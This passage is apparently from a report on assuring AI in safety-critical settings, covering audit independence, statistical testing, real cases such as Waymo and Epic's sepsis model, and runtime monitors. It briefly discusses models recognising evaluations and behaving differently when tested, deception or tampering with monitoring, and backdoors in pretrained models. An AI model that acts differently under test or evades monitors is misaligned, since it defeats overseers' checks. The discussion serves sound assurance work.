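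The method has limits, some of which Khuu and colleagues acknowledge. They studied only one card in depth, may have misread or missed claims, and would need to interview the people who wrote the card to find out whether OpenAI recognises these requirements. OpenAI probably wouldn't recognise at least one of them, "GPT-5 shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", because its own framework tracks AI self-improvement as a danger that calls for safeguards. The number of claims is also a poor measure of support, since one good test can provide more support than 29 weak statements. A gap in the card may also reflect only what OpenAI chose to publish.

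### Who asks, and how independent they are

Different people need to ask these questions because they are responsible for different claims. Adler and Klaes distinguish three kinds of claims. A supplier makes claims about a component, a manufacturer about a whole system in its intended use, and an operating company about the system in actual use. The weld company can answer for its model's performance on test images, but only the plant, as duty holder, can answer for whether its inspectors have become careless. An independent assessor checks both sets of answers. A regulator can also check them, and can stop the plant from using the system.

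Outside help isn't always an independent check. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that developers sometimes bring in third parties for extra expertise or staff, and that this work is less about evaluating safety claims. "Outside experts tested the model" may therefore mean only that the developer needed more specialists, such as biologists.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence without detection. On control, people who review their own work get 0, a second team in the same organisation gets 1, a separate firm paid by the audited company gets 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3. Shared technology matters because it can lead to shared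 errors. If the audited system reads weld radiographs and the assessor checks them with an AI built on the same underlying model, both may miss the same cracks.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it relied on the audited system's own account of what it did. The grading is useful because it doesn't treat a separate company as automatically independent, but the grades come from reasoning and a mathematical model and have not yet been tested on real audits. Independence also doesn't make up for asking the wrong questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

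### Access, trade secrets and payment

How much access an assessor needs depends on the question. To count the known defects the model flags, the assessor only needs to submit images and read the results. To find out whether inspectors' mistakes got into the training labels, the assessor needs the training data, which the company may regard as a trade secret or may have promised other customers it would keep private. Participants in the nuclear exercise expected similar difficulty getting code.

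*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) borrows solutions from other industries for giving auditors access to confidential material. Auditors can work on the company's premises, sign confidentiality agreements, or divide the material so that only some of them see the most sensitive parts. They can also run tests in a secure computing environment that protects the company's secrets and stops the company from watching the tests and preparing for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an arrangement, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without good reason, the paper recommends that auditors count the refusal against it.

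Developers of the most capable general-purpose models usually decide who gets access to them. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe these models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An assessor who faces these risks has a reason to avoid the most awkward questions.

Payment creates a similar pressure. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but an auditor may still hope for another contract next year. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be difficult to meet in frontier AI, because a firm that audited only six developers would get at least one-sixth of its fees, or about 17%, from one of them.

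### Graded audits of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to rate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the audit can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, or gaps between documents and practice |
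| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of models, safety cases, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas the auditors didn't sample |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspections at short notice, tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

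They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters even for basic questions, such as the one about versions in the weld table. At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for what it has deployed. At level 2, they check that the model they examined is the one the public is using. From level 3 upwards, the funding must come from someone other than the audited company.

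American policy has moved towards outside audits during 2026 but has not settled on a level. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI has backed a measure to make independent audits compulsory, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

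In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor the company hires and pays can reach at most grade 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The companies have also given themselves until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so the first auditors may start work before these standards exist.

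## Evidence from testing and from use

Several of the assessor's questions about the weld inspection concern how many known defects a person or a system misses. Before testing this, the assessor has to decide how many defects to include, because a model that catches 20 out of 20 may be very good or may have been lucky.

### How many tests a claim needs

A model that misses 1 defect in 20 has a 95% chance of catching each one, so its chance of catching 20 in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Catching 20 out of 20 defects is therefore weak evidence that a model misses fewer than 1 in 20, and even weaker evidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

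In general, if a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To support the claim that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence, the assessor runs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

> (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Suppose a system passes a test only if it completes n independent trials without a failure. For a system that fails at rate p or worse to pass at most one time in twenty, n must be at least the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 1 − p, which is close to 3/p when p is small. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 trials therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

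The table gives the number of trials for three claims, including tests in which the system fails once or twice.

| Failures in the test | To support "below 1 in 5" | "Below 1 in 10" | "Below 1 in 100" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 29 | 299 |
| One | 22 | 46 | 473 |
| Two | 30 | 61 | 628 |

In use B, the model alone may miss no more than 1 defect in 100. (All figures in the weld example are invented.) To show this, the plant must test the model on 299 defects with no miss or on 473 with one, and it must choose between these tests in advance. If it plans for 299 but extends the test to 473 after seeing one miss, a model that misses exactly 1 in 100 has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

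The model has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A model that misses 1 defect in 200 is twice as good as the plant requires but has just a 22% chance of catching all 299. At 1 miss in 1,000, the chance is 74%.

### Why a second reader needs almost as much evidence

In use A, the model has to catch at least 80% of the defects that inspectors miss. This is a much weaker requirement, and a test in which the model catches all of 14 such defects is enough to support it. But inspectors miss only 5 defects in 100, so collecting 14 that they missed takes about 280 defective welds, nearly as many as the 299 needed for use B.

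If 3 welds in 100 are defective, the plant has to check more than 9,000 welds by ultrasound or a similar method to find 280 defective ones.

Even then, the inspectors' own miss rate remains uncertain. If they miss 14 of the 280 defects, the plant can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 8 in 100. At 8 in 100, with a model that catches 80% of what they miss, 1.6 defects in 100 would enter service, which is over the limit. The plant could avoid this problem by testing the people and the model together, but the target for the whole inspection is 1 in 100, so that test again needs 299 defects. Relying less on the model limits the damage it can do but hardly reduces the evidence the plant has to collect.

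Real nuclear projects have the same shortage of defects. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposal, discussed with Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station, for AI to make the first assessment of weld radiographs. One AI component would sort the images into cleared and defective, and another would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review every image with defects that need action, but only a sample of the cleared images. This makes the proposal close to use B.

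ONR explains that defect images are scarce because manufacturing quality is high and few welds are defective. Testing the model takes longer when there are fewer defects to test it on. The companies' target is the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting a defect that needs action, at 95% confidence. According to the table above, the model must detect 29 such defects without a miss to meet that target. The invented plant's target is ten times as strict and requires about ten times as many defects.

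The developers also train and test these models only on images of defects. This makes good use of scarce material, but the test can't measure how often the system would flag a sound weld.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a weld inspection. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a critical system whose probability of failure must be below one in a billion per hour. The 3/p rule requires 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, the test would still take 340 years.

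Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft software and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered whether developers could avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but they objected that nobody can establish independence at such low failure rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

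In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* illustrated the problem with a simple calculation. If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. A 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failure requires 990 failure-free hours of testing, which is practical, but reducing the chance of failure to one in a billion requires billions of hours. Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, could raise the level of reliability an assessor can support, but not by enough to close this gap.

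Engineers can often test conventional software with a few well-chosen inputs. If a program should open a valve at 100 degrees, they test it at 99, 100 and 101 and assume it behaves predictably at other temperatures. Adelard warns that this assumption may not hold for AI, because models have failed on inputs far from any expected boundary. A person also usually has to label each test case or judge each output, so automating millions of tests is difficult.

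Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research institute RAND. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

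### Starting from what is already known

The zero-failure formula ignores anything the assessor knew before the test, such as how a model performed during a year of reading welds at another plant. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge, because it starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and adjusts those probabilities as results arrive. But few people can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate, and the probabilities they choose can determine the result.

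Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or a few beliefs, then calculates the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

Suppose that before the test for use B, the assessor is 80% sure that the model misses no more than 1 defect in 1,000. The least favourable case is that the model misses exactly 1 in 1,000 if the belief is right, and only just more than the allowed 1 in 100 if it is wrong, since a model that barely breaks the limit is the hardest to catch. After n defects with no miss, the assessor's confidence that the model meets the limit is at least:

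> (0.8 × 0.999^n) / (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.99^n)

The Bayesian calculation reaches 95% confidence after 173 defects, compared with 299 under the simpler zero-failure test. An assessor who starts 90% sure needs 83, but one who starts 50% sure needs 326. The last figure is higher than 299 because the zero-failure test limits how often bad models pass, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that this particular model is good.

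A single miss reduces confidence to zero, because the least favourable reading of the assessor's belief is then that the model was either perfect or bad, and the miss rules out perfect. Zhao and colleagues (2020), who applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, let the assessor also state a lowest credible failure rate. If the assessor adds that every weld model misses at least 1 defect in 10,000, confidence can recover to 95% only after 621 defects, including the one missed.

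The method is an improvement for modest targets because it makes the assessor write down a belief that others can challenge. Its weakness is that the assessor needs evidence for the 80%. A year's record at another plant might support it if the pipes and X-ray equipment are similar. A record from the previous version of the model is harder to use. Adelard notes that even changing the order of the training data can significantly change the resulting model, and expects any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation. The old record may support some initial belief about the new version, but the plant can't simply add the old trials to the new ones.

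### Waymo's driving record

Few AI systems have an operating record large enough to test claims about rare accidents, but the driverless taxi service run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, does. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo (2026), they were covering more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, they would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July.

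Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. They cover only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the service used, which did not include freeways. Since busy districts have more crashes, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

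| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The injury figures amount to 841 fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The headline of Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, presents these 841 crashes as 841 injuries.

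There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo raised the human rate to account for the roughly 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that go unreported to the police, and a sceptic might distrust that adjustment. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the American road safety institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024.

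IIHS found a smaller reduction, 68%, in crashes of all kinds that a person would normally report to the police. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Researchers had to judge which of the companies' 736 reports described crashes that a human driver would have reported, and they kept 22%. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company published its driverless mileage.

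The comparison for serious injuries rests on far fewer events. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human rate is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The results for single cities need more care. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 10. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of that record. Waymo had none in Atlanta either, but in an earlier release it put the expected number there at only 1.2, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

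The evidence doesn't yet settle how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. The published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Their benchmark also covers rural roads and freeways, so it's a poor match for city taxis, and Waymo advises against comparing its driving with a national average.

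The record also has limits that more miles on the same streets won't remove. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The cities get little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The software has also changed over the several years in which the miles were driven. If a new version goes into every car, it gathers about 50 million miles in three months, enough to compare injury rates but far too few to compare deaths.

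Before releasing a new version, Waymo makes a separate safety case that its cars are safe enough. It doesn't present the comparison as proof of this, but uses the crash record after release to check that the process is working.

### What breaks the formula

The calculation of 299 defects assumes that each test case is an independent draw from the cases that will arise when the model is in use. If that assumption is false, the resulting number does not support the claim.

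The cases in a test may be easier than those the system meets in use. The retrained model in the earlier example missed 45 of 100 faint defects but 5 of the 900 others. Its chance of passing a test on 299 defects drawn at random from the plant is less than one in four million. If the company leaves out the faint defects, perhaps because nobody noticed them when collecting the images, the chance rises to 19%.

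Testing a model on images from the same collection it was trained on can fail to reveal that it has learned the wrong feature. Adelard describes how a model meant to find anomalies in medical X-rays could instead learn to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive examples. The model would do well in the test, because the name appears in those images too, but fail at a hospital with a different name.

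Test cases may also be related. Suppose the company photographs 30 defects from ten angles each and reports no misses in 300 images. If a model that catches a defect from one angle nearly always catches it from the others, the images amount to about 30 independent trials, enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 10 but not below 1 in 100. Similar problems arise with consecutive video frames or with welds made by one welder on one day.

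Repeated testing is harder to spot, because each report looks sound by itself. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, all of which miss exactly 1 defect in 100, and tests each on a fresh set of 299 defects. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the company sends the plant only a passing version's report, the plant will see a perfect score. The other common shortcut is to retrain a model on the defects it missed and test it again on the same set. The second score partly measures memorization of the test set. The assessor should ask how many versions the company tested and whether anyone used the results to change the model.

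When real defects are scarce, developers may turn to artificial ones. ONR advises deciding at the start of a project whether synthetic data, or data from other applications, would be appropriate. Synthetic images can help with training, but they are weaker evidence in a test. If the software that generates the images can't produce a kind of crack that accounts for 2% of the plant's defects, the model could pass a million synthetic tests and still miss every crack of that kind. Similarly, more simulated driving reduces the uncertainty about how a car behaves in the simulator, but it doesn't reduce the error from whatever the simulator gets wrong. Adelard points out that even the most detailed simulations simplify something, and that developers have little understanding of how small differences in data affect a model. To support a claim about the real world, someone has to compare the simulator's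 results with real ones.

General-purpose models may recognise that they are being tested, a problem that is unlikely to arise with a weld reader. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of earlier conversations and tasks, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one record of each kind, the best model rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

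A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, and running more tests of the same kind can't reveal the difference. Until 2015, Volkswagen exploited the same weakness in emissions testing, using software that detected the laboratory test and reduced its diesel cars' emissions only then. The cars could pass any number of laboratory tests, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. For a general-purpose model, the nearest equivalent of road testing is to build tests from records of real use and to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

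### A sepsis alarm and a missile detector

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that gave patients a regularly updated sepsis risk score, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time.

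Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. Of every 1,000 stays, 66 involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 181 of the 1,000 stays, catching 22 of the sepsis cases and missing 44. The study included more than 2,500 cases of sepsis, so chance can't explain the gap between this result and the published performance. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. That may be so, but Epic thereby concedes that the published performance did not carry over to a new hospital without tuning.

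A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggests a further reason for the poor result. The model ranked patients correctly 62% of the time when it used data from before they met the criteria for sepsis, but 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, when it used only data from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. It seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which is of little use in an early warning. Epic had revised the model by 2022, when *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022) reported that the company now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. The Michigan result therefore refutes the performance claim only for the original version.

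A US Air Force target recognition program performed poorly for a different reason. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (December 2021), reports a test described by Major General Daniel Simpson. The program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. When it then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time.

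The 90% figure in this case was the program's own confidence in its answers on the second task, not a test result. People often misreport it as accuracy, saying that the program was 90% accurate in the laboratory and 25% accurate outside it. Adelard advises against relying on such confidence values in operation because there is little evidence of how they relate to the probability of being right. An assessor who sees "90%" in a report should ask whether it came from counting correct answers or from the software's own estimate.

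Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets. Defense One adds that more data can be hard to get, since pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much scarcer than pictures of pedestrians. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes a later Air Force experiment in which AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, although some of the plans were not viable. Because that experiment tested planning, it does not show whether the Air Force has fixed the problem with target recognition.

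## Evidence from design, development and human oversight

By the 3/p rule, a safety function that may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Engineers can rarely run that many, so they also rely on evidence about how they built the system, who else checked it, and what would stop a mistake from becoming an accident.

### Two legs in British nuclear practice

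*Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) formally defines the two legs of evidence that ONR expects for software in safety systems. The first leg, production excellence, is "a demonstration of excellence in all aspects of production", from the initial specification to the commissioned system. The second leg, independent confidence-building measures, consists of assessments of the software by independent people, using techniques that differ from those used in production.

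Suppose a supplier writes software that stops a pump when a bearing gets hotter than 90°C. To demonstrate production excellence, the supplier provides the specification, the design derived from it, the coding rules, review records, and tests of every function. For the independent measures, a team from outside the company analyses the finished code with its own tools and examines the supplier's test programme. The team may also run statistical tests, which EDF Energy (2012) included in its two-legged approach to justifying software-based reactor systems.

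No single activity can count towards both legs, because the independent measures have to catch mistakes missed during production. Suppose the specification gives the limit as 194°F (90°C), but the sensor reports in Celsius. The programmers compare the reading with 194 and test the code with readings of 193, 194 and 195. Every test passes, yet the pump would run until its bearing reached 194°C.

An outside team that reran the supplier's tests would be independent, but it would use the same method and get the same passes. If the supplier instead heated a real sensor, it would find the mistake, but this would be part of good production, and the plant would still have no independent evidence.

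### Why both legs weaken for a trained model

Adelard expects systems containing AI to need the same two legs and finds problems with each. Production excellence starts from a specification, but for a trained model the training data largely replace the specification. The weld company may specify that its model must flag every rejectable defect, but if the training labels contain inspectors' mistakes, no design document records how the labels differ from that requirement.

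The next difficulty is tracing the designers' intentions through to the finished product. In the pump software, a reviewer can point to the line of code that compares the temperature with 194 and ask why. A trained model has no line that rejects cracks, only millions of numbers set by training. If it misses a crack, the developers can add similar images to the training data and retrain it, but this changes its behaviour on every image and may make it miss cracks it used to detect.

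This is also why compliance with a development standard is weaker evidence for a trained model. These standards work largely by having engineers find and remove faults introduced at earlier stages.

Engineers have not settled what good practice is for AI. Adelard describes AI development as often experimental, with methods that depend on the data and the algorithm, so guidance can go out of date quickly. In a 2024 paper reported by Nuclear Engineering International, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators said that standards for nuclear AI did not yet provide enough assurance where failure would have serious consequences. Several general standards have appeared since 2024, but Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) still describes them as too immature to be a solid foundation. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023),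 has no technical changes from the previous issue, and its next major review is due in December 2026.

Independent checks are limited because an outside team can't learn much by reading a trained model. The team often has to treat the model as a black box, feeding in images and checking the answers. The developers have already done this, so the independent check can end up being the same activity performed by different people. An outside laboratory can make its check somewhat more independent by collecting its own welds and cutting them open to establish which are defective. If it uses the company's labelled images, its tests will include the company's labelling mistakes.

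In its route map, Adelard suggests that ONR consider replacing the two legs with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence. This would help with AI, because an assessor would ask what each test supports before asking which leg it belongs to. The replacement should still require independent and different checks, because a model's developers are even less able than the pump's programmers to find their own mistakes by inspection.

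### What developers can still show

Adelard wants developers to justify the integrity and sufficiency of their data and its relevance to the application. Suppose the weld company trained its model on 12,000 images. (All figures in the weld example are invented.) A good record would give the steel, wall thickness and X-ray detector for each image, and say who labelled it and on what basis. The assessor might find that 11,500 of the labels came from inspectors' opinions, and that only 12 images show cracks in pipe with walls under 10 mm thick.

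Evidence about training data is more useful for identifying weak claims than for supporting strong ones. Having only those 12 images is a strong reason to doubt the model's performance on thin pipe. Having 1,200 would remove that reason, but it wouldn't establish that the model had learned to find the cracks.

The right mix of data can also differ between training and testing. Adelard suggests that developers may need to over-represent rare but dangerous events, such as leaks, in training so that the model learns to recognise them. If the company does this with cracks, it can't use the same mix to estimate how often the model will be right at the plant.

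Many developers start with a model that another company trained and adapt it with their own data. They may know little about the original data, which could contain a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model misbehave in particular circumstances. Adelard accepts that this risk may be justifiable in lower-hazard uses, where training a new model would take more effort than the risk warrants. The assessor would still need enough detail about the original data to judge whether they are relevant.

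Configuration control, the practice of recording which version of everything went into a system, applies to AI with little change. For a model, the record has to include the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model. The company can calculate a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the model's file changes. If the plant's copy has the same checksum as the tested copy, the assessor has good evidence that they are the same model.

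Conventional methods still work on the code around the model. Static analysis examines a program without running it and can prove, for example, that the program never divides by zero. At the weld plant, ordinary code opens each image, passes it to the model, compares the model's score with the threshold and sends the result to the release software. If this code records a score of zero for a file it can't open, the plant will release that weld even though the model never processed its image.

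Some of the plant's audit questions, such as whether it can release a weld too early, concern software whose correct behaviour engineers can specify exactly. Here, the requirement is that no weld enters service without a valid score. Engineers can then check every path through the code, and both legs apply to this software in full.

### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range. Khlaaf objects that such proofs don't carry over to machine learning, which is true of most models but not of small neural networks.

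In a common type of network, each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs. It passes on the sum if the sum is positive and passes on zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of neurons that are on or off, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. The difficulty is the number of patterns:

> n neurons have up to 2^n on-off patterns, so 300 neurons have up to about 2 × 10^90

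Verification programs avoid listing every pattern of on and off neurons. If a program can show that a neuron's sum stays between 1 and 4 for all the inputs being considered, the neuron is always on for those inputs, and the program can skip every pattern in which it is off.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a method of this kind to 45 prototype networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The paper proved that most of the networks would not report "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. It also identified an input that made one network break a different requirement.

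The size limit depends on what engineers want to prove. Proofs that cover a whole operating range have mostly been for networks with few inputs and hundreds or thousands of neurons. Image models are much larger, so the properties proved about them have to be narrower. The 2022 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), but the problems involved only limited changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel.

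For the weld model, a proof might establish that no slight change in brightness could remove the flag from one particular radiograph. It couldn't establish that the model finds cracks, because nobody can define every crack in terms of pixels, and larger computers won't solve that problem.

Control systems are more promising, because engineers can often write down what safe behaviour means. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trained small networks to steady simulated machines, including a pendulum and a simplified drone. For each machine, the training also produced a quantity that behaves like energy. A verification program then proved that this quantity keeps falling from every starting point in a defined region, so the machine must settle. The proof assumes that the equations used to model the machine are correct, which may not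 be true of a real drone with a damaged propeller.

### Moving the claim to a monitor

Engineers who can't show that an AI component behaves well can instead limit the consequences when it doesn't. Adelard distinguishes three claims they might make: that the system can tolerate any output from the AI, that something else will prevent the harm, and that the AI removes more risk than it adds.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an architecture in which a weakly assured component needs a strongly assured one to compensate, such as a guard that checks its behaviour while it runs. They criticise AI developers who try to reduce risk only by adjusting the model, comparing this approach to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Nuclear plants already use protective limits on pressure, temperature and flow that don't depend on detailed knowledge of conditions inside the reactor core.

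Take an invented example in which an AI component controls the heater of a pressure vessel that is damaged above 350°C. A conventional cutout switches off the heater if the vessel gets too hot. At full power, the heater raises the temperature by 2°C a second. The cutout takes five seconds to work, during which the vessel can warm by another 10°C, and its thermometer may read up to 3°C too low. The cutout must therefore act at a reading of:

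> 350 − 10 − 3 = 337°C or below

The calculation assumes that the AI does the worst it can, which is to leave the heater at full power, so nobody has to know how it makes decisions. But the safety case now needs evidence for four other claims:

1. Overheating is the only way the AI component can damage the vessel, and 350°C is the correct limit.
2. The heater can't warm the vessel faster than 2°C a second, whatever the AI component commands.
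3. The cutout works within five seconds, with a stated maximum rate of failure.
4. The AI component can't disable the cutout, and no single fault can affect both.

The first claim deserves the most attention. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the software failures in modern aircraft accidents to flawed safety requirements. They say that no such accident has come from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, the cutout may work perfectly while the AI weakens the vessel by heating and cooling it hundreds of times a day.

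The AI's own failure rate still matters. Suppose the cutout fails once in 1,000 demands. If the old controller overheated the vessel once in ten years, the vessel would be damaged about once in 10,000 years. If the AI overheats it once a year, it would be damaged about once in 1,000 years. To keep the old level of safety, the plant needs either a cutout ten times as reliable or evidence that the AI overheats the vessel no more than once in ten years. By the 3/p rule, that evidence would take 30 years of operation without overheating, or three years on ten similar vessels.

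A monitor can also be expensive. Suppose the AI runs the vessel at 335°C to increase output, and normal variations trigger the cutout once a week. If each restart takes 12 hours, the plant loses 26 days of production a year. Running at 325°C would avoid most of the stops, but the plant would lose some of the extra output it bought the AI to get. Adelard adds that frequent false alarms can also increase risk, because they can strain other equipment and operators.

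Temperature is easy to monitor, but in other systems the monitor's task may be nearly as difficult as the AI's. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor, and the table shows how they apply to the weld plant.

| Monitor | What it checks | At the weld plant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs are within the stated operating conditions | Rejects images from an unapproved detector | Unfamiliar inputs may look normal |
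| Health | The model's internal state or stated confidence | Sends uncertain images to an inspector | It depends on the model it is meant to check |
| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within safe limits | Raises an alarm if the model stops flagging welds | It can't recognise an individual missed crack |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. These monitors usually learn from the training data which inputs are familiar, so gaps in the data can cause errors in both the model and its monitor.

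A monitor may catch only some of an AI component's errors, as a proposal for sorting nuclear waste shows. ONR describes an AI component that would pick out particular items by sight and a conventional gamma detector that would then check how radioactive they are. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items. The existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category, and the companies want to match that while working faster. If the detector checks only the items the AI picks out, it will catch false alarms but not the items the AI misses. To catch those, the plant would have to scan the remaining waste too.

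Use B at the weld plant has the same difficulty, since any device that could find every missed crack would make the model unnecessary. The plant can add a partial safeguard by pressure-testing the new pipes, filling them with water at more than their working pressure. A weld that bursts during the test is unlikely to hurt anyone. If the model misses 5 in 100 defects and the limit is 1 in 100, the test would have to catch at least four in five of the missed defects. It may do that for large cracks, but a small crack can survive the test and grow in service.

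Sometimes a conventional program can check the AI's answer before anyone acts on it. An AI component might propose a thousand designs for a bracket, and engineers could calculate the strength of each one. Even if 999 fail, the result can be safe and useful, as long as the calculation correctly identifies the one that works.

### Human oversight as a subclaim

If a safety case relies on a person to catch an AI component's mistakes, it needs a subclaim that the person will do so often enough and soon enough. Adelard warns that organisations often put people in this position to act as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

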